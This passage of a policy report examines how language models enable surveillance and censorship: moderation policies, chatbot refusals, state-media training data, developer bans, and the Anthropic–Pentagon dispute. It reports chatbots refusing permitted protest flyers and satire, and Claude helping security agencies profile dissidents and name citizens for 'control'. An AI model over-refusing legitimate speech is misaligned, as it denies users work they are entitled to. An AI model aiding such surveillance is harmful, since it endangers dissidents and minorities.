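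American courts apply the First Amendment, not the Covenant's test, but Young's findings also show how the deportation policy would fare under that test. The Covenant permits restrictions to protect national security but not to silence critics of a foreign government's war, so the policy fails that part of the test however accurate the software is. The government would also struggle to show that the policy is necessary, because an opinion about arms sales is poor evidence that somebody plans violence. A narrower check could pass, such as one in which an officer reads a named applicant's public posts for threats, applies a specific legal ground and gives the applicant a chance to answer. That is much closer to reading a suspect's messages with a warrant.

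The case also adds to the evidence on chilling effects. The unions report that members have deleted accounts, left leadership posts and stopped attending protests. The government replies that this evidence consists of survey totals and descriptions of anonymous people. But Young found after a full trial that the officials' conduct had chilled the plaintiffs' speech. The arrests may well account for more of the chilling effect than the AI does.

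Monitoring of this kind isn't confined to one party. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, notes that in March 2021, under President Biden, the US Postal Service used AI tools to follow right-wing accounts that discussed protests against lockdowns. The group wants Congress to bar police forces that receive federal money from using AI to analyse the sentiment of posts across whole populations.

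### A language model trained on intercepted conversations

In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, was training a language model on phone calls and text messages it had intercepted from Palestinians. Ordinary models had learned mostly from written Arabic, and the unit wanted one that understood spoken dialects. Analysts would be able to ask it questions about people under surveillance. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not determine whether the unit had started to use it.

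The military declined to discuss the model but said that it uses various intelligence methods to stop terrorist attacks. That is a legitimate aim, and Israel has suffered such attacks. But one intelligence source told the reporters that AI tools also helped to track human rights activists and Palestinian construction in the West Bank, which have no obvious connection to preventing attacks. Even if the unit never misuses the model, proportionality is a problem because training it required the private conversations of a great many people whom nobody suspected. Palestinians in the West Bank live under military rule and have little chance of contesting this use of their conversations.

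An older argument against mass interception was that it didn't work. James Ball, who reported on the Snowden files for the Guardian, recalls in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) that the American agency behind those programmes could show Congress only one success, a case involving an $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. He attributes this to the agency collecting more than it could analyse. Language models remove much of that limit. If they make interception effective, governments will find it easier to argue that it is necessary, and critics will have to rely more on the argument that it is disproportionate.

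### Employers who read staff messages

Employers have lawful reasons to look at work messages, such as investigating harassment or leaks. In February 2024, CNBC reported that large American companies, including Walmart, Delta and Starbucks, used software from Aware to analyse messages in workplace chat programs such as Slack. Aware's data came from more than 3 million employees. The company said its analytics product reported the mood of groups without naming anyone, while a separate tool could identify individuals in cases such as threats. CNBC's report doesn't establish that language models did the analysis. Such monitoring is worrying because employees also use these channels to complain about pay or discuss forming a union, and in a team of four, a drop in the group's mood may still reveal who is unhappy.

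The Covenant binds states, but states must also protect people's privacy from employers. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania had failed to protect the privacy of an engineer whose firm had read his Yahoo Messenger conversations. The Romanian courts had not properly examined whether the firm had warned him in advance, had a good reason to read the messages and could have used a less intrusive method. A company that runs every message through a model without a specific suspicion would find it hard to show that no less intrusive method was available.

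European AI law leaves a gap for software that infers employees' emotions from text. Since February 2025 the EU has banned most systems that infer these emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices. Software that detects anger in a worker's voice is therefore generally illegal, but software that detects it in the worker's chat messages only has to comply with other rules, such as data protection law.

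### The same moderation model can remove threats or dissent

Social media companies use similar models to remove threats and abuse. Suppose someone posts, "Everyone to the ministry on Saturday. They will regret touching our pensions." A moderation model receives this post with one of two hypothetical written policies.

| Policy in the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove posts that threaten violence against a person or urge others to commit it. Keep criticism of officials and calls to protest. | Keep |
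| Remove posts that threaten public order, including calls to unapproved gatherings and hostility towards state bodies. | Remove |

The two rows differ only in the policy, and the operator can switch policies in a minute. A model that is better at recognising veiled threats will probably also be better at recognising veiled calls to protest.

This approach is already practical. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, needed to sort thousands of chatbot answers into refusals and compliant answers for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Its staff labelled 1,090 answers, wrote criteria for a small language model designed to apply written policies, and revised the wording until the model reproduced their labels almost perfectly. The model then agreed with human reviewers on 97% of 390 new answers. This is close to a best case, because refusals are much easier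 to recognise than sarcasm.

Platforms can change their policies abruptly. Meta rewrote its rules on hateful conduct on 7 January 2025, and the Oversight Board later criticised the change as "hastily" announced, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address 'human rights impact'*. Meta loosened its rules, but a company under pressure could tighten them just as quickly.

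Supporters of automated moderation point first to the volume of content that platforms must review. TikTok said in 2025 that automation carried out more than 85% of its removals, and that its moderators had to watch 60% fewer graphic videos as a result. In a Kenyan lawsuit, doctors diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder. Supporters also expect one model to apply a rule more consistently than thousands of tired moderators.

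That consistency holds only within a single model. Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million synthetic sentences about 125 social groups and found that the systems often disagreed about the same sentence. Whether a platform removes a post can therefore depend on which supplier it has chosen.

Platforms also often remove content by mistake. Meta estimated in January 2025 that one or two of every ten of its removals were mistakes. After it relaxed its rules and its automated enforcement, it reported about half as many mistakes in the United States, while bullying and harassment rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of views. Hartmann and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services and found that they relied heavily on words for groups, such as "black", wrongly flagged replies that opposed hate speech, and missed hatred expressed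 indirectly.

*AfriHate* (2025) tested models on hate speech in 15 African languages and found that performance depended heavily on the language. Speakers of languages with little training data therefore risk having more harmless posts removed and seeing more threats left online.

Government pressure can also make moderation illegitimate. In October 2025 Facebook removed a group that tracked ICE agents in Chicago after the Justice Department contacted Meta. The department said people were using the group to target agents, and Meta said the group had broken its rules on coordinated harm. Mark Zuckerberg had earlier complained that the Biden administration pressed Meta to remove posts about COVID-19, including satire. Neither case required a language model, but a platform that moderates with one can extend a request about a single group to every similar post.

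The State Department has also put pressure on the people who study and moderate platforms. In May 2025 Rubio announced visa restrictions, which he presented as a defence against foreigners who censor Americans. Bloomberg Law's *State Department Sued Over Visa Policy Tied to Social Media Work* (2026) reports that researchers sued, arguing that the policy chilled their work. A judge suspended the policy on 14 July 2026. According to EIG Law's *Federal Court Temporarily Blocks Visa Restrictions Targeting Social Media Researchers*, it had allowed officials to deny or revoke visas over work in fact-checking and content moderation.

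### When the chatbot declines to criticise

A chatbot can also restrict speech by refusing to help someone write. The Oversight Board tested this in March 2026 with ten models from six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The test covered five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place, the Board sent every model seven prompts about each of four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, and repeated each request five times. All 14,000 requests were in English and came from an Australian address, and 13,524 of them produced a usable answer.

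When the Board asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones. Some models cited a policy against criticising named leaders but wrote the flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles III. When the Board asked for opinions instead, the refusal rates didn't differ significantly, but the models were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive places, often because of the danger to the protester.

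That advice suggests one innocent explanation: a model may refuse in order to protect a user who could go to prison. This is a poor reason to refuse someone in Australia. The Board could not determine the cause, and the test used only seven prompts in one language. The Board warns of "censorship-by-proxy", but without evidence of state orders or pressure, this would not be censorship in the strict sense.

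In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) kept each request identical except for the place it concerned. Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when that place was China than when it was a foreign or fictional one. The models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express opinions, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found the same priority in Chinese censorship of social media. The gap between China and other places also appeared in open-weight models, so users abroad may download the restriction along with the model. The experiment cannot show whether regulation, training data or something else caused this gap.

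Training data can influence a model without its developer intending it. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced this in six studies. The first compared a large public training dataset with Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese-language portion, shared long passages with those articles. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so removing those sites would leave most of the material in the dataset.

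Commercial models had evidently learned from Chinese state media text. When given the first ten words of a distinctive state-media phrase, they completed it correctly in 3% to almost 10% of cases. To test how such text affects a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, a small open-weight model, on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on only 6,400 state-scripted articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other state news and ordinary Chinese web pages also shifted its answers, but less.

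The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. Across 37 countries with a language spoken mostly within their borders, models also described governments more favourably in the local language where the media were less free. This result is a correlation, and the researchers acknowledge that each study on its own has other possible explanations. The Llama experiment is the strongest evidence of causation, though it used a small, old model.

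ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that the researchers found no evidence that governments had tried to influence chatbots this way. Governments have a reason to try now that the effect is public.

The pressure is more direct in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy in July 2026 against AI companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls that concern speculative but says the Oversight Board found a real problem. A rule against secret distortion could serve users well, but it would require a government agency to decide which political answers are distorted.

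## Can AI developers prevent these uses?

A company that runs a language model on its own servers can forbid surveillance in its usage policy, train the model to refuse to help with it, and close the accounts of people who break the rules. Most public knowledge of how well this works comes from reports by two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, about users they have caught.

### What the rules forbid

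The table paraphrases the main surveillance clauses of four developers, each in the version of the date given.

| Developer | What the rules forbid |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (October 2025) | Monitoring or profiling people without authorisation, social scoring, inferring sensitive attributes |
| Anthropic (September 2025) | Tracking people's location, emotions or communications without consent, finding content to censor for a government |
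| Google (December 2024) | Tracking or monitoring people without their consent |
| Meta, for the open-weight model Llama 3.1 (2024) | Collecting or inferring sensitive personal information without the rights and consents the law requires |

The clauses differ most in what makes monitoring acceptable. Google and Anthropic require the consent of the person watched, which a secret police force does not have. Meta requires only what the law requires, so a government that has legalised the monitoring can comply. When OpenAI first closed accounts over surveillance, in February 2025, it cited a ban on "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", according to the AI Incident Database. That wording leaves open whether a state can authorise the monitoring of its own citizens.

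### What OpenAI has found

The February 2025 accounts were probably Chinese. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) reports that the users had ChatGPT write and proofread sales material for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". The tool was meant to search X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms for posts about Chinese politics, especially calls to demonstrate for human rights in China. ChatGPT also helped one user debug code that seemed to belong to the tool. According to the sales material, findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

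OpenAI could not verify claims that Chinese security services used the surveillance tool, and it did not know whether anyone had put the code to use. It saw no sign that the tool ran on its own models. The code mostly referred to a small version of Llama 3.1, running locally. *OpenAI Uncovers Evidence of A.I.-Powered Chinese Surveillance Tool* (Metz, 2025), in the New York Times, reported evidence that a Chinese security operation had built the tool. OpenAI's case study supports the weaker conclusion that somebody was writing such a tool and promoting it as one that Chinese security services used.

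OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes two more planners. One asked for promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. It would scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. The other, probably connected to a government body, wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". This would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning of travel by people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk. The proposal did not define "high-risk".

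OpenAI does not mention a refusal in either case. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do any monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that a Chinese agency had used either system. Other users asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT found only public information, which answered neither question.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

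The user's other status reports covered "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. In them, the user described 300 operators in one province and similar teams elsewhere. The teams used AI for monitoring, profiling and translation, mostly with models they ran themselves, and said they had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models. They also tried to get foreign platforms to censor for them. The user claimed operators had filed thousands of complaints against a dissident, Hui Bo, to get his X account restricted.

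OpenAI could check part of this. Its investigators found the anti-Takaichi campaign's unusual hashtag on several platforms from late October. They also found traces of a hoax the user had described about another dissident's death. Hui's account was indeed restricted, but they could not tell why. They could not confirm the claim about DeepSeek and Qwen, and the figure of 300 operators comes only from the user. There is therefore good evidence of the harassment but little of AI monitoring.

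OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) is mainly about propaganda, but it includes one surveillance request. Users whose vocabulary resembled that of Chinese police asked for the concept of a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download videos for analysis and send risk alerts. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but no ideas for collecting it. OpenAI could not establish which institution the users worked for. Partial answers like this are hard to judge because any such system needs storage, but general advice about storage is easy to find.

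Two later OpenAI reports are about propaganda rather than surveillance. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) summarises the other, an October report on similar front organisations.

### Anthropic's users went further

Most of the people OpenAI caught wanted help describing or designing a monitoring tool. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several people who had the company's model, Claude, do the monitoring itself. The report is the strongest public evidence so far that security agencies use language models to analyze the words of particular people.

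A cyber police unit in a Chinese city used Claude to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A linked user from a police academy asked for a report on "stability maintenance". Claude refused at first but later produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", a term that covers intercepting petitioners, coercive questioning and close monitoring. A local state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents abroad and asked it for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

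Another user, probably a contractor for Chinese government clients, had Claude process from 15 to more than 30 news articles a day, score them for political sensitivity and turn them into briefings for officials. This task resembles the one given to a language model in the leaked Chinese dataset, but here Anthropic could also see the resulting briefings.

The report also supports the argument that language models save labour. Anthropic describes a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups. The work once required many teams of analysts, but one office now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. The unit's targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong.

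Not all such customers are Chinese. A unit that Anthropic links to Iranian security agencies analysed 155,216 tweets and singled out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. A commercial operation, apparently run by or for the Israeli-Singaporean firm S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time, and Claude returned the writers' locations, demographic groups and political leanings, with a confidence rating for each. This commercial form of attribute inference includes political opinions, which Staab and colleagues left out of their test. Anthropic closed the account while the project was still a pilot.

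Claude declined requests about covert interrogation and, from the Iranian units, explicit requests for profiling and propaganda. But it did much of the Iranian units' software work, and in one of the Chinese police cases it complied over many sessions without any safeguard intervening. Anthropic banned the accounts in every case and says it is using the findings to improve its detection and training. All these users used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, so the cases do not show how the more capable Fable and Mythos models would have responded.

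### How far to trust the reports

Each company sees only its own users. OpenAI calls its October 2025 cases a "limited snapshot" and says they looked like the work of individuals, not of institutions that had adopted ChatGPT on a large scale. A police force that runs DeepSeek on its own computers will not appear in OpenAI's reports unless an officer mentions the practice while using ChatGPT. The number of published cases is therefore a very poor measure of how common these uses are.

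Many of the details also come from people with reasons to exaggerate. A salesman wants it to seem that embassies rely on his tool, and an official wants superiors to believe that an operation worked. Anthropic's evidence is less vulnerable to exaggeration because it includes what Claude produced, such as the guidance on ten citizens. But Anthropic still has to infer who the users were. It has only low confidence that the user who tracked Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security, and outsiders cannot inspect the records.

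OpenAI also has an interest in how readers see China. Its October 2025 case study begins with its own submission to the White House on AI policy and a contrast between "democratic AI" and authoritarian regimes. Its June 2026 report is about Chinese accounts that criticised American data centres, which OpenAI's business depends on, and calls them a foundation of American technological leadership. This interest may influence which cases the company investigates and publishes, but it doesn't make the findings false, and anyone can look up the anti-Takaichi hashtag. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers too, and none of the surveillance cases described here involves an American or European government agency.

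### Requests that look like ordinary work

Better training would not catch every abusive request, because many of them resemble ordinary office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that may be innocent or abusive depending on the context. For example, a marketing firm also needs software that searches social media for mentions of a name, and the model usually cannot determine whether the name belongs to a product or a dissident's newspaper.

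Even when the purpose is clear, models often help. Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, put 55 plainly worded surveillance requests to the free web version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026. They judged that it gave substantive help with 33 of them, or 60%. They chose the requests to cover many kinds of surveillance, not to form a representative sample, so the figure does not estimate how often ChatGPT assists surveillance in general. Some requests, such as one for a facial recognition system with several cameras, could pass as normal technical work, and many had nothing to do with monitoring text. They asked each question only once and requested short answers. Still, the result shows that a user needs no special skill to get some help.

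Like a censor, a developer that looks for abusers after the fact is searching for something rare, so most of the conversations its classifier flags will be harmless. Unless investigators read the flagged conversations, the company will ban many innocent customers. The search also requires the company to analyse what all its users write. This is surveillance by this report's definition, though most customers have much less to fear from losing an account than from having a police file.

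### When the customer is the American government

A government agency that buys a model openly can negotiate its terms and retaliate if the developer refuses. This has happened to Anthropic twice.

In September 2025 the news site Semafor reported that Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working for federal law enforcement because its policy did not allow domestic surveillance. The limits affected agencies such as the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE. Two senior officials told Semafor they worried that Anthropic enforced its rules selectively for political reasons and kept the wording vague enough to allow this. The complaint about vagueness had some merit, since the policy did not define domestic surveillance. Rival developers' rules left more room for lawful police work. Such rules are clearer for the police but give people no more protection than the law already does.

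The second dispute was with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with it in July 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the appeals court's opinion to recount what followed. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused.

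President Trump and Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk to national security. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they told every federal agency to permanently stop using the company's products and forbade defence contractors to do any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. OpenAI soon announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said also ruled out domestic mass surveillance.

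The government's main argument is that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. According to heise's *Anthropic vs. Pentagon*, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that command of the military lies with the president and the department, "not with a technology company". The Pentagon also said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was already illegal. If that is right, Anthropic's clause would not hinder the department, but it would not add any protection either.

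Amodei replied that the law has not kept up with AI. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these records into a picture of anyone's life. On this view, lawful surveillance can still be mass surveillance. A contract that allows "any lawful use" requires only legality, the first part of the human-rights test. But it is odd to rely on a company to uphold the other parts, since nobody elected it and it can change its terms, as Anthropic had already done. Anthropic's clause also mentions only Americans, so it might not protect the foreigners whose posts the State Department checks in visa decisions.

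The argument in court has been about punishing Anthropic with a supply-risk label. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges that the department could simply decline to buy Claude. The company says the government is shutting it out for disagreeing, which could happen to any contractor.

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the department had used two statutes. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the measures in March and rejected what she called the "Orwellian notion" behind them. In August she found the designation before her unlawful and described the government's supporting record as "slim".

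The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation, ruling two to one on 25 September that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. Anthropic said it was considering further review. The trade association CCIA objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and creates more uncertainty for contractors. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. So a developer can still refuse to supply a model for mass surveillance, but it may lose other business as well as the contract.

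### Models that run out of the developer's sight

Bans, refusals and contract terms work only while the developer controls the model. Once somebody has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot see the prompts, close an account or take the files back. Meta's licence covered the Llama model named in the "Peer Review" code, but Meta would have had to learn of the use and then pursue somebody in China to enforce it. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which does not limit what people use the model for.

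Anthropic's report describes a case in Mali in which a ban came too late to stop a surveillance platform. A single subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build the platform, called Lakana 360, for the state intelligence service. It covers all three national mobile operators, with about 25 million SIM cards, and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. A language model can write a dossier on any phone number without the court order that Malian law requires for some of these records. Anthropic banned the subscriber, which ended Claude's part in the design work. But the platform runs on the client's premises with local models, so the ban did not affect it.

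Closed models still seem to have some advantage for these users. The consultant chose Claude for the engineering, and the Chinese propagandists in OpenAI's June report used ChatGPT although they could have used Chinese models. OpenAI says it cannot tell why. If the reason is quality, banning these users slows their projects, as long as the ban comes before the software is finished. Bans may matter more for demanding tasks such as identifying anonymous writers, at which the open-weight model tested by Desai and colleagues did far worse than Claude.

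Sorting posts is much easier. The Llama model in the "Peer Review" code has 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and is small enough to run on a good home computer. Developers of open-weight models can try to keep instructions for making a pathogen out of the training data, but they can't easily leave out the ability to sort posts, because picking out posts that criticise a minister takes the same skill as picking out reviews that criticise a hotel.
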